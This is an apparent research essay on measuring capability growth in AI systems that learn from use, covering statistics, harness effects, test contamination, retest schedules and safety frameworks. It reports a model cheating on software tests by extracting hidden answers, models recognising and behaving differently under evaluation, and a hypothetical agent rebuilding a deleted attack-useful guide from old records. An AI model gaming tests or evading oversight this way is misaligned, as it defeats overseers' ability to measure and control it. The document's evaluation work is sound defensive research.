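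Two projects on smaller languages used related statistics. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) found that only three Portuguese benchmarks gave a reasonably steady signal as a model trained, and *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) kept six of ten Hindi benchmarks. Both define the signal-to-noise ratio as the mean score divided by its standard deviation across checkpoints. This ratio is a poor guide for finding growth because improvement itself raises the standard deviation. A benchmark that climbs smoothly from 20% to 60% gets a ratio of about 3, while one that stays within a point of 40% gets about 40. Both projects also check whether scores rise with training, which matters more than the ratio when evaluating a learning system.

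A better ratio for this purpose divides the expected gain by the variation between repeated runs of one frozen copy. The evaluator can estimate the gain by testing a system known to be stronger. If that system scores 20 points higher on benchmark A, where repeated runs vary by 5 points, the ratio is 4. If it scores 6 points higher on benchmark B, where runs vary by 1 point, the ratio is 6, so B is more likely to reveal learning. The published ratios come mostly from small open models and ordinary tests of knowledge, mathematics and code, so an evaluator will have to measure new ones for tests of attack skills.

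### Watching many domains at once

A suite with 20 domains gives chance 20 opportunities. If the evaluator runs an independent test in each at the 5% level and the system has learned nothing, the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

Weekly testing would produce about 52 false alarms a year, half of them apparent gains.

Statisticians have several corrections for this. Bonferroni's divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the 20 needs a probability of at most 0.25%, or a z of at least about 3.0. Holm's method compares the smallest probability with 5%/20, the next with 5%/19 and so on, and accepts results until one fails. The Benjamini–Hochberg method controls the share of alarms that are false. It finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th smallest probability is at most k × 5%/20, and accepts the first *k* results. If the three smallest probabilities were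 0.10%, 0.26% and 0.60%, and the rest were large, Bonferroni would accept one gain, Holm two and Benjamini–Hochberg all three.

The corrections also depend on how the evaluator groups the tests. *IRTIQA* (2026), a study of whether agents that improve themselves in English also improve in Urdu, applied Holm's method within groups of three comparisons, so the smallest probability must be below 1.7%. The study of mechanical limits applied it across all 40 tests, which lowers the threshold to 0.125%. An evaluator should choose the grouping before seeing any scores. Corrections can change many conclusions. *evalci* (2026) re-analysed a public comparison of models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant after correction.

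Every correction for multiple comparisons causes some real gains to be missed. A test with an 80% chance of detecting a certain gain on its own has only a 41% chance after Bonferroni's correction for 20 domains. Restoring the 80% would take about 90% more items. In research, the lower chance of detection may be acceptable to avoid false discoveries. It is much too low in a test for a dangerous ability, because a false alarm leads to a second test, while a missed gain could leave a dangerous system without adequate safeguards.

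Testing in two stages gives a better balance between false alarms and missed gains. The evaluator first screens every domain at the uncorrected 5% level, then retests only the flagged ones on new items at the same level. If nothing has changed, the chance that any domain is flagged in both tests by luck is about 1 − (1 − 0.05²)²⁰ = 5%, the same protection that Bonferroni gives. But the chance of catching the real gain is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% instead of 41%, and doubling the number of items in the second test raises it to 78%. On average, the evaluator would have to retest only one domain that had not changed. If a second test of a dangerous ability is inconclusive, the evaluator should keep watching that domain closely, because failing to confirm a gain doesn't rule it out.

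### Small gains that add up

Suppose every update makes a system half a percentage point better at network attack. The evaluator compares each version with its predecessor on 500 items, and 10% of the items switch between pass and fail. The standard error is 1.4 points, so the expected z is 0.35. Each comparison then has about a 5% chance of showing a significant rise, compared with 2.5% if the updates did nothing.

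After 20 such updates, the system is 10 points better. If the evaluator compares the latest version with the original reference checkpoint, and the results on 20% of the items have changed by then, z is about 5. Comparing each version with the previous one still helps to find which update caused a sudden jump, but it can't show that the system is no more dangerous than the one the developer approved.

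Outside evaluators also use their conclusions about one model to judge the next. METR had judged that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to create certain serious risks, and on that basis it called GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a "low-risk incremental improvement". It also measured the new model's 50% time horizon, at 2 hours 42 minutes, so its judgement did not rest only on the model's similarity to GPT-5. If a developer reasoned this way about every update without measuring again, a series of seemingly small changes could produce a system very different from the one METR examined.

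If a fixed reference checkpoint's only test run was unlucky, every later snapshot's gain will look larger than it is, so the evaluator should run the checkpoint several times. Testing many snapshots against it also makes it more likely that one will appear to improve by chance, just as testing many domains does. In Kotawala's leaderboard analysis, methods that remain valid however often someone looks at the results roughly doubled the required threshold, though a z of 5 would still pass.

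### One model under two harnesses

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much the same model's score can vary with test conditions. The benchmark consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% under the Standard harness and 99.9% under the Provider Adapter. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that earlier work remains available.

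| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores also differ in reasoning effort. Switching the harness changes the score by 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. Varying the effort changes it by up to 45 points under the Standard harness but only about 3 under the Provider Adapter, so an evaluator who tested one setting under one harness would learn little about the others.

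OpenAI had seen a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and summarised old messages instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in high scores, but its own products also use these settings.

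Comparing scores from different harnesses can make growth look larger than it is. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many accounts, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, even though Sol's score came from a different harness, the Standard one. That comparison suggests a rise of 92 points. With both models on the Standard harness, the rise was 55 points, which is still very large.

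ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a neutral way to compare models from different companies, while OpenAI recommends tests that match real use. Someone tracking one system over time has little need for neutrality between companies, so the settings people actually use are the better choice, as long as both copies are tested under them.

Reasoning effort deserves particular care because operators can change it after release. Kaplan trained a small reasoning model on subtly harmful medical advice. With reasoning on, its answers barely shifted until 90% of the training examples were harmful, but with reasoning off, they shifted steadily as that share grew. Although this is evidence about disposition in one small model, it is a good reason to test a learning system under every reasoning setting that users can choose.

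### How to score a run that cheats

Changing the scoring rules can affect a result more than changing the harness. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits faults in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. For example, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended on how METR scored those attempts.

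| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these measurements robust. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several long tasks, which is why the interval in the second row is so wide. Counting cheating as failure probably underestimates ability on any task the model could have solved without cheating. METR concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models.

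The amount of cheating may change between the two copies of a learning system. Suppose the reference checkpoint honestly solves 40 tasks out of 100 and cheats on 5, while the snapshot honestly solves 42 and cheats on 25. Counting cheating as failure gives a gain of 2 points, and counting it as success gives 22. Excluding the tasks where each copy cheated gives about 14, because the scores become 40 out of 95 and 42 out of 75. The evaluator should report all three gains and, where possible, repair the faults that allowed the cheating and run both copies again. Some of the cheating is also evidence of ability, since a system that has become better at exploiting faults in its test environment may be better at exploiting faults elsewhere. Those logs should go to whoever tracks the system's cyber skills.

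### What to hold fixed

The conditions to hold fixed depend on why the evaluator is testing. To measure what a system has learned, the evaluator should keep everything the same except what the system itself has changed. Both snapshots of the system should get the same items, instructions, tools, token and time limits, number of attempts, reasoning effort, graders and rule on cheating. A scaffold change counts as part of the snapshot only if the system made it itself.

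An evaluator deciding on safeguards should look for the conditions in which each version performs best. People who want to misuse a system will try different prompts and tools, and a setup tuned for the old version may not suit the new one. The reference checkpoint should get the same amount of elicitation, measured in staff hours or the number of setups tried. Otherwise, the apparent gain includes whatever the evaluators have learned about prompting since the first test.

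These invented scores show how the two can get mixed up when the evaluator has also improved the harness.

| | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Reference checkpoint | 20% | 35% |
| Snapshot | 28% | 50% |

An evaluator with only the original score on file would see a gain of 30 points. The gain is 15 points when both versions are tested under the new harness and 8 points under the old one. The snapshot's 50% is the score that matters for safeguards. The released system's 35% under the new harness also matters, because it shows that the system was already more capable than its first test suggested.

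### Items the system may have met before

A model with frozen weights and no memory can have seen test items only in its training data. A system that learns from use can also be exposed to them later, when a user pastes in a benchmark problem or a web search returns a published solution. It can even learn from the test itself, unless the evaluator tests a read-only copy of the system. A higher score on a public benchmark is therefore weaker evidence of a general gain in a learning system than in a frozen one.

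Reserved items, which nobody publishes, reduce this problem. ARC Prize keeps a set that it calls Semi-Private alongside its public games and used it for Astra's two headline scores. A higher score on public items doesn't prove exposure, since the two sets may differ in difficulty. Comparing the gains on each set removes most of that difference:

excess gain = gain on public items − gain on reserved items

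Suppose the reference checkpoint scores 40% on the public items and 35% on the reserved ones, and the snapshot scores 60% and 38%. The gains are 20 and 3 points, so the excess is 17 points. With a few hundred items in each set, chance is unlikely to explain this excess, and the evaluator should suspect that the system was exposed to the public items or trained on very similar ones.

Another remedy is to write new items that test the same skill. For a network attack test, engineers could build a new network with different machines, names and passwords but the same kinds of flaws. Items written after the snapshot can't be in its weights or memory. But they may be easier or harder than the old ones, so the evaluator needs to run both the snapshot and the reference checkpoint on them. If the snapshot's lead is about the same on old and new items, exposure probably explains little of it. Reserved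 items lose their value if they leak into the live system's logs or training data, so the evaluator needs a way to replace them.

Evaluators can search an agent's learned notes and skills for the text of test items or their solutions, which they can't do with its weights. A gain that comes from a stored solution can still be dangerous. An agent that has stored a working exploit for a widely used program may have learned nothing general about finding flaws, but it can now attack anyone who runs that program. The evaluator should discount the score as a measure of general skill and still record the exploit as a danger.

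### When a model recognises the test

Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. The newest laboratory statement on this is OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published on December 3, 2026. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI reports that this ability grows with each model generation, so a test that seemed realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next. OpenAI warns that evaluators may then overestimate or underestimate how often a model will misbehave in real use.

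*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, in which a judge model linked awareness of being tested to a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts. The figure was between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that these percentages don't show how much the model's behavior changed, or in which direction.

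In an OpenAI study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in similar real tasks. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points according to Infobae, although many people would expect models to behave better when they know someone is watching. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's true purpose or a false one moved its results substantially in opposite directions. The study covers only six models, and the test and real tasks match only approximately.

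These findings concern behavior and don't show how often recognition affects ability scores, but they make a low score weaker evidence that a system lacks an ability. Suppose a capable system would normally fail a certain test 5% of the time, and an incapable one 95% of the time. A failure is then 19 times as likely from the incapable system. If recognising the test made the capable system fail a fifth of the times it would otherwise have passed, its failure rate would rise to 24%, and a failure would be only about 4 times as likely from the incapable system. A pass would still be about 15 times as likely from the capable system, so it would be almost as strong evidence as before.

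Recognizing a test can also distort the comparison between a snapshot and its reference checkpoint if learning has changed how the system interprets the test. An evaluator who finds no gain should check how often each copy mentioned being tested, and look for the ability in other evidence, such as performance on similar real work.

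## Assembling the suite and deciding when to run it

The most realistic tests are too expensive to run often, so an evaluator can run cheaper tests more often and use the results to help decide when to run the expensive ones.

### Three layers

The first layer runs on every update, or once a day if the system is constantly adding to its notes. It should contain a sample of items from each broad domain, mainly to detect forgetting, and a set of expert questions for each dangerous subject. It also needs short tasks that each cover one step of an attack and that the reference checkpoint completes between 20% and 80% of the time. The evaluator should also save a list of the notes and skills the system has added since the last run, which requires almost no resources.

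At the price assumed earlier, $5 per million tokens, 2,000 broad items and 300 expert questions cost about $58. Sixty short tasks, limited to 200,000 tokens each, cost at most another $60. A company that updated its model every five hours would spend about $4,000 a week on this layer.

The first layer does not have to detect a gain on any particular day, because a real gain is usually still there the next day. Suppose a gain has a 30% chance of setting off an alarm each day, and an unchanged system has a 5% chance. Over a week, the chance of at least one alarm is 92% for the gain and 30% for the unchanged system. If the evaluator acts only after two alarms in a week, the chances of acting are 67% and 4%. This works only if the evaluator draws a fresh sample of items each day, because reusing the same items would tend to repeat the same error.

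The second layer consists of targeted tests that run monthly, or sooner if something changes. They should compare the reference checkpoint, the snapshot with its learned state on, and the snapshot with its learned state off. For one domain, 100 agentic tasks at 2.5 million tokens each cost up to $1,250 per configuration, or $3,750 for all three. A false alarm wastes an expensive follow-up test, but a miss may leave a gain unnoticed for another month. The evaluator should therefore use enough items to detect the smallest gain that would matter.

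The third layer consists of simulated attack ranges and trials with human participants. Developers run it before a major decision about safeguards, after the second layer has confirmed a gain, and perhaps once a year regardless. If these tests miss a capability, no later test will detect it, so a developer should treat an inconclusive result as a reason to keep safeguards in place.

| Layer | When it runs | Computing cost | Error it can tolerate |
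|---|---|---|---|
| Short set | Every update, or daily | About $118 per run | False alarms, and misses on single days |
| Targeted tests | Monthly, or when something changes | About $3,750 per domain | Some false alarms, few misses |
| Attack ranges | Before major decisions, or yearly | $20,000 for 20 attempts by each of two copies | Almost no misses |
| Human trials | Rarely | Mostly staff, laboratory space and participants | Almost no misses |

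### Reasons to test again

Rerunning the second layer on fixed dates is simplest, but a busy agent can learn a great deal between them. Each of the other common triggers also misses some cases.

| Reason to retest | Growth it catches | Growth it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Slow growth from any source | Fast growth between dates |
| Training compute | Gains from large training runs | Gains from cheap updates, notes and skills |
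| Amount of experience | Steady growth from heavy use | A large gain from a few instructive tasks |
| New tools or permissions | New abilities that need no learning | Better use of existing tools |
| A moved score | Growth from any source, if a cheap test covers it | Growth in abilities that only expensive tests measure |

An evaluator should set several triggers for retesting and retest as soon as any one of them occurs. The best trigger for a learning agent is the number of relevant tasks it has completed since the last test. For example, a thousand repairs to server software probably teach an agent more about attacking networks than a thousand changes to button colours.

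The tests of learning speed described earlier can help set the interval:

tasks between tests ≤ (safety margin / fastest learning rate) − tasks handled during testing and response

Suppose a system scores 30% on a cyber test, and the developer wants new safeguards ready before the score reaches 45%. In trial runs, the system gained at most 1.5 points per 100 relevant tasks, so it could gain the 15 points in 1,000 tasks. If it handles 400 tasks while the evaluator tests it and the developer adds safeguards, the next test should begin within 600 tasks. At 200 tasks a week, that is three weeks. The system could also improve suddenly, so three weeks is the longest the evaluator should wait.

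### What frameworks and law require

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, called for new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every three months. It also required a safety buffer, so that the tests would give warning well before a model became dangerous. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) reports finishing one round of tests three days late because its teams were improving their elicitation. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. In one domain, it had not designed its tests to establish the required sixfold buffer, and it said its techniques couldn't predict such a buffer with confidence. The interval formula above has the same weakness, because it depends on predicting how fast the system will learn.

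In Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, Anthropic committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, keeps these reports. In its recommendations for the industry, it adds that a developer could analyse a broad category of models together instead of each release separately. That could suit a system with hundreds of versions, but only if the analysis specifies how much a version may change before it falls outside the category. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi observes that flexibility is the policy's fundamental design principle. This flexibility lets Anthropic test early when it has reason to worry, but makes it hard for outsiders to predict when it will do so.

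Under guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025, a company that modifies another developer's general-purpose model normally becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission presents this figure as indicative, so a company near the limit should check the current text. The rule assigns a provider's duties but doesn't set a date for retesting.

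The EU's Code of Practice comes closer to a retest rule. The July 2025 version has signatories define points at which they will run lighter evaluations, for example by time, training compute or user access. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks that cover internal use of their models. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The threat of a fine would give a developer a legal reason to follow a precise retest rule in its framework, but it also gives developers a reason to keep the wording vague. Many frameworks already use phrases such as "as appropriate" for important actions.

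An effective update that uses little or no training compute could avoid triggering a new test under most of these rules. Thomson's final training run cost less than $450,000. At the same prices, it would exceed the one-third limit only if training the original model had cost less than $1.35 million, which is implausible for a model with 397 billion weights. The run would also be unlikely to increase effective compute fourfold. A new skill in an agent's memory uses no training compute at all. A calendar rule would eventually catch either change, but perhaps months later. The Code could catch both if the developer had chosen suitable triggers.

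Rules tied to a new release have a similar gap. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A pause on new models doesn't by itself stop agents already in use from building up memories and skills.

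### Testing each update before adopting it

Two papers from November 2026 propose a stricter approach, in which an update must pass a test before the system can keep it. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) gives the statistical version. The evaluator freezes the proposed update and tests it on new items. The update must clearly outperform the current system on at least one chosen objective. It must also not be much worse than a fixed reference on any protected ability, and it must satisfy rules on matters such as permissions. An update that passes then runs for a limited time on a small share of real work.

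Lonkar's test also allows for a scorer that favours the new version, perhaps because an AI judge likes its style. A second sample compares that scorer with a more trustworthy method, such as a panel of people. The gain that counts is

lower bound = measured gain − √(2 ln(1/e) / n) − [measured optimism + √(8 ln(1/e) / m)]

where *n* is the number of test items, *m* is the number of items in the second sample, and *e* is the permitted error rate for each bound. For the *j*th update and *R* tests, e = 3α / (π²j²R). The rate shrinks with each update so that the chance of ever accepting a bad one stays below α, however many updates the system proposes.

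Lonkar simulated 3,000 series of ten updates, some helpful and some harmful. When the scorer overrated updates by 25 points, an uncorrected test accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 series, while the corrected test accepted none. However, with 5,000 items in each sample, the corrected test accepted only 53% to 76% of the helpful updates, depending on the scorer's bias. It also accepted a harmful update in every series when the second sample was unrepresentative and showed a bias of only 5 points instead of the true 25.

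These guarantees require very large samples. To reliably confirm an effect 10 points beyond the required minimum, Lonkar's example needs 84,564 samples per test for the first update and 231,929 for the hundredth. The ordinary paired test described earlier needs about 150 items to detect a 10-point gain when 20% of the results change. Lonkar's method needs more because it allows for any pattern of scores, covers the whole series and checks the scorer. The scorer check alone needs 67,651 samples for the first update, which would take people about 5,600 hours at five minutes each. If a program can verify every answer without error, as it can when an exploit either works or fails, the check is unnecessary and the same formula gives about 4,200 items.

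The framework has not yet been tried on a real agent. It also sets a minimum for protected abilities but no maximum, so an update that made a system 30 points better at writing exploits could pass. An evaluator watching for danger would need to add a ceiling:

measured gain + margin of error ≤ largest permitted gain

The evaluator then has to show that any gain is small enough, which a test with few items can rarely do.

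*Safe Personal RSI* (2026), from the team behind the health assistant Kicker, reports an experiment with real models. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, but the researchers changed only the assistant's written instructions. They tested two deliberately risky changes on three models, using 29 cases such as an email designed to obtain private health information. One change encouraged the assistant to accept reasonable offers without asking its owner, and the other also told it to share requested mailbox details and stop asking questions.

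The procedure rejected 20 of 21 attempts to adopt these changes, but the attempts were repeated trials of the same two edits. Only 12 of the rejections were for risk, and the other eight were for failing to improve usefulness. The procedure's benefit was clearest for the small model Qwen3-14B, which committed violations in 21 of 140 attack runs with its original instructions, but in 39 and 55 runs when the researchers adopted the two edits directly.

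The results for GPT-5.6 Sol were less convincing. Neither edit caused more than one violation in 140 runs, yet the procedure rejected all eight attempts, seven of them because of usefulness. In four extra trials with simpler scoring, it eventually accepted an edit every time, with usefulness gains of only 0.001 to 0.010. Some decisions therefore depended on differences close to zero, and the procedure used averages without accounting for random variation.

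The team also tried to repair risky edits, but none of 20 repairs based on fixed templates passed. A repair written by a language model cut violations on GPT-5.6 Luna from 9 to 0 in 84 runs, but so did a rule the team wrote by hand. These tests measured violations and task completion, so they can't show whether an update made a model more capable of serious harm.

### Replacing a full benchmark

An evaluator who replaces a saturated benchmark, such as a cyber test on which scores are near the maximum, loses the link between past and future scores. To preserve it, the evaluator should run both the old and new benchmarks on the same saved snapshots.

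| Copy | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Reference checkpoint | 60% | 17% |
| Week 4 snapshot | 80% | 35% |
| Week 8 snapshot | 92% | 61% |

The gap between the old and new scores varies in percentage points but is almost constant on the scale behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, where a score *p* becomes ln(p / (1 − p)). The three old scores become 0.4, 1.4 and 2.4, and the new ones −1.6, −0.6 and 0.4, so the new test is about 2 units harder throughout. If a later snapshot scores 75% on the new test, it would probably have scored about 96% on the old one. The evaluator can continue a single series on this scale.

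If the gap changes from one snapshot to the next, the tests might be measuring different skills, and the evaluator should report two separate series. Whether or not the gap changes, the new test needs a score for the original reference checkpoint.

The overlap should begin before scores on the old test approach 100%. On a 400-item test, the 95% interval is about 0.5 units wide on this scale for a score of 80%, but about 1.7 units wide for a score of 98%, which makes it much harder to link the two tests.

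Sometimes the reference checkpoint needs replacing, perhaps because its software no longer runs. Lonkar proposes a "bridge test" that compares the old and new references before the change. Any tolerated differences add up. If each new reference may score up to 2 points higher than the last on a test of a dangerous skill, and the current system may score up to 3 points higher than its reference, then after four replacements the system could score 4 × 2 + 3 = 11 points higher than the original reference. The developer should set a limit on that total. The sum applies only if the test stays the same, so an evaluator should avoid replacing the reference and the benchmark at the same time.

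### A coding agent over twelve weeks

In a hypothetical case, a company uses an agent to repair its internal software. The model's weights stay fixed, but the agent writes notes and skills as it works. Before the agent starts, the evaluator saves a reference checkpoint and builds 20 small networks, each of which takes 12 steps to attack.

The evaluator and the company also agree that if the agent completes any attack, or if it gains more than one step on average and a second test confirms the gain, the company will restrict it until new safeguards are ready.

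| Test | Week 0 | Week 4 | Week 8 | Week 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad average, 20 domains | 71.4% | 71.6% | 71.2% | 71.5% |
| Cyber questions, out of 300 | 291 | 292 | 291 | 293 |
| Short cyber tasks, out of 60 | 27 | 30 | 36 | 39 |
| Attack range, average steps | 3.1 | Not run | 4.3 | 5.6 |
| Attack range, complete attacks | 0 of 20 | Not run | 0 of 20 | 2 of 40 |

At week 0, the reference checkpoint already answers 97% of the cyber questions correctly. The evaluator keeps these questions to detect losses but relies on the short tasks to detect gains. The next full run on the attack range is due in week 12.

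By week 4, the agent newly completes six short tasks and newly fails three. The paired result is z = 3 / √9 = 1.0, which chance could easily produce. The company lets the agent continue.

The week-8 snapshot newly completes 13 short tasks and newly fails four, which gives z = 9 / √17 = 2.2, so the evaluator runs the range test earlier than planned. On the same 20 networks, the snapshot gets further than the reference checkpoint on ten, less far on four and equally far on six. By an exact paired test, a split at least this uneven would have an 18% chance of occurring if the two were equally capable, so the gain remains unconfirmed.

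The evaluator doesn't treat this as a clean result. The company lets the agent keep working but gives it no new permissions. If the pattern from week 8 is real, about 53 networks would give an 80% chance of confirming it. The engineers have time to build 40 new ones.

In week 12, the reference checkpoint averages 3.2 steps on the new networks and the snapshot averages 5.6. The snapshot gets further on 26 networks, less far on six and equally far on eight, so z = 20 / √32 = 3.5. The average gain is 2.4 steps, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 3.3. The agent also completes two attacks. Both parts of the rule apply, so the company restricts the agent.

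With its learned state turned off, the snapshot averages only 3.3 steps, so almost all of the gain comes from its notes and skills. In the logs, the reference checkpoint usually stops when it needs administrator rights. The newer agent has written itself a guide to repairing failed software releases, which lists the places where servers often store passwords. The guide is useful for the agent's job, but it also helps with getting administrator rights in an attack.

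The company deletes the guide, and the average on the 40 networks falls to 3.6 steps. Five working days later it is back up to 4.9, because the agent has rebuilt much of the guide from old session records. Similarly, in the Kicker experiments, a deleted memory reappeared after an 11-minute wait because its source was still available. The company deletes the guide again and also blocks the agent from those records. Five days later, the average is 3.7. The company returns the agent to its normal work but permanently removes its access to stored passwords, and the evaluator schedules the next range test for week 16.

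With only broad tests in the suite, the score would have moved from 71.4% to 71.5%, and the evaluator would have concluded that the agent had not changed. Adding the cyber questions would not have helped, because the agent was already near the maximum score on them and gained only two correct answers. The company would probably have renewed its approval and left the agent with access to the passwords.

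### Cost, and the case for monitoring instead

A company that can spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on one training run can afford such a suite, though cost is the most obvious objection to it. Each attempt at the range in this example uses up to 20 million tokens, or $100 at the assumed price. The evaluator makes 280 attempts, including those after each fix, for a total of up to $28,000. Thirteen weekly runs of the first layer add about $1,500. The engineers who build 60 networks and read the logs may well cost more than the computing.

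A small company might not be able to pay for this, and even a large one can't run human trials every month. Several developers could share the cost by paying an outside evaluator to maintain one private set of networks. A company can also reduce the number of tests it needs by limiting what the agent can learn or access. An agent with no network access needs fewer range tests than one that manages servers, although the evaluator should test it again before anyone grants that access. However, nobody has yet shown how often a layered suite catches dangerous capability growth in a real learning system.

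Another objection is that developers should monitor real use instead, but monitoring shows only the abilities that people happen to use. In the twelve-week example, employees asked the agent to repair software, so a monitor would have recorded successful repairs and no attacks. Monitoring does cover tasks that no evaluator thought of, can reveal actual misuse, and avoids some of the problems caused by models that recognise tests.

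Monitoring can also produce so many false alarms that people overlook rare events. Suppose one session in 100,000 involves an attack, and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless sessions. In a million sessions, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms and at most ten true ones. Changes in use also make growth hard to measure, because a rising success rate may only mean that people are asking for easier work.

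Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes extensive monitoring of the company's internal use of its models, but also discusses the limits of that monitoring and argues separately about what the models can do covertly. Monitoring is most useful for deciding when to test early. If an agent starts writing skills about passwords, or suddenly finishes server repairs in half the time, the evaluator can run the cyber tests that day instead of waiting for the next scheduled date.
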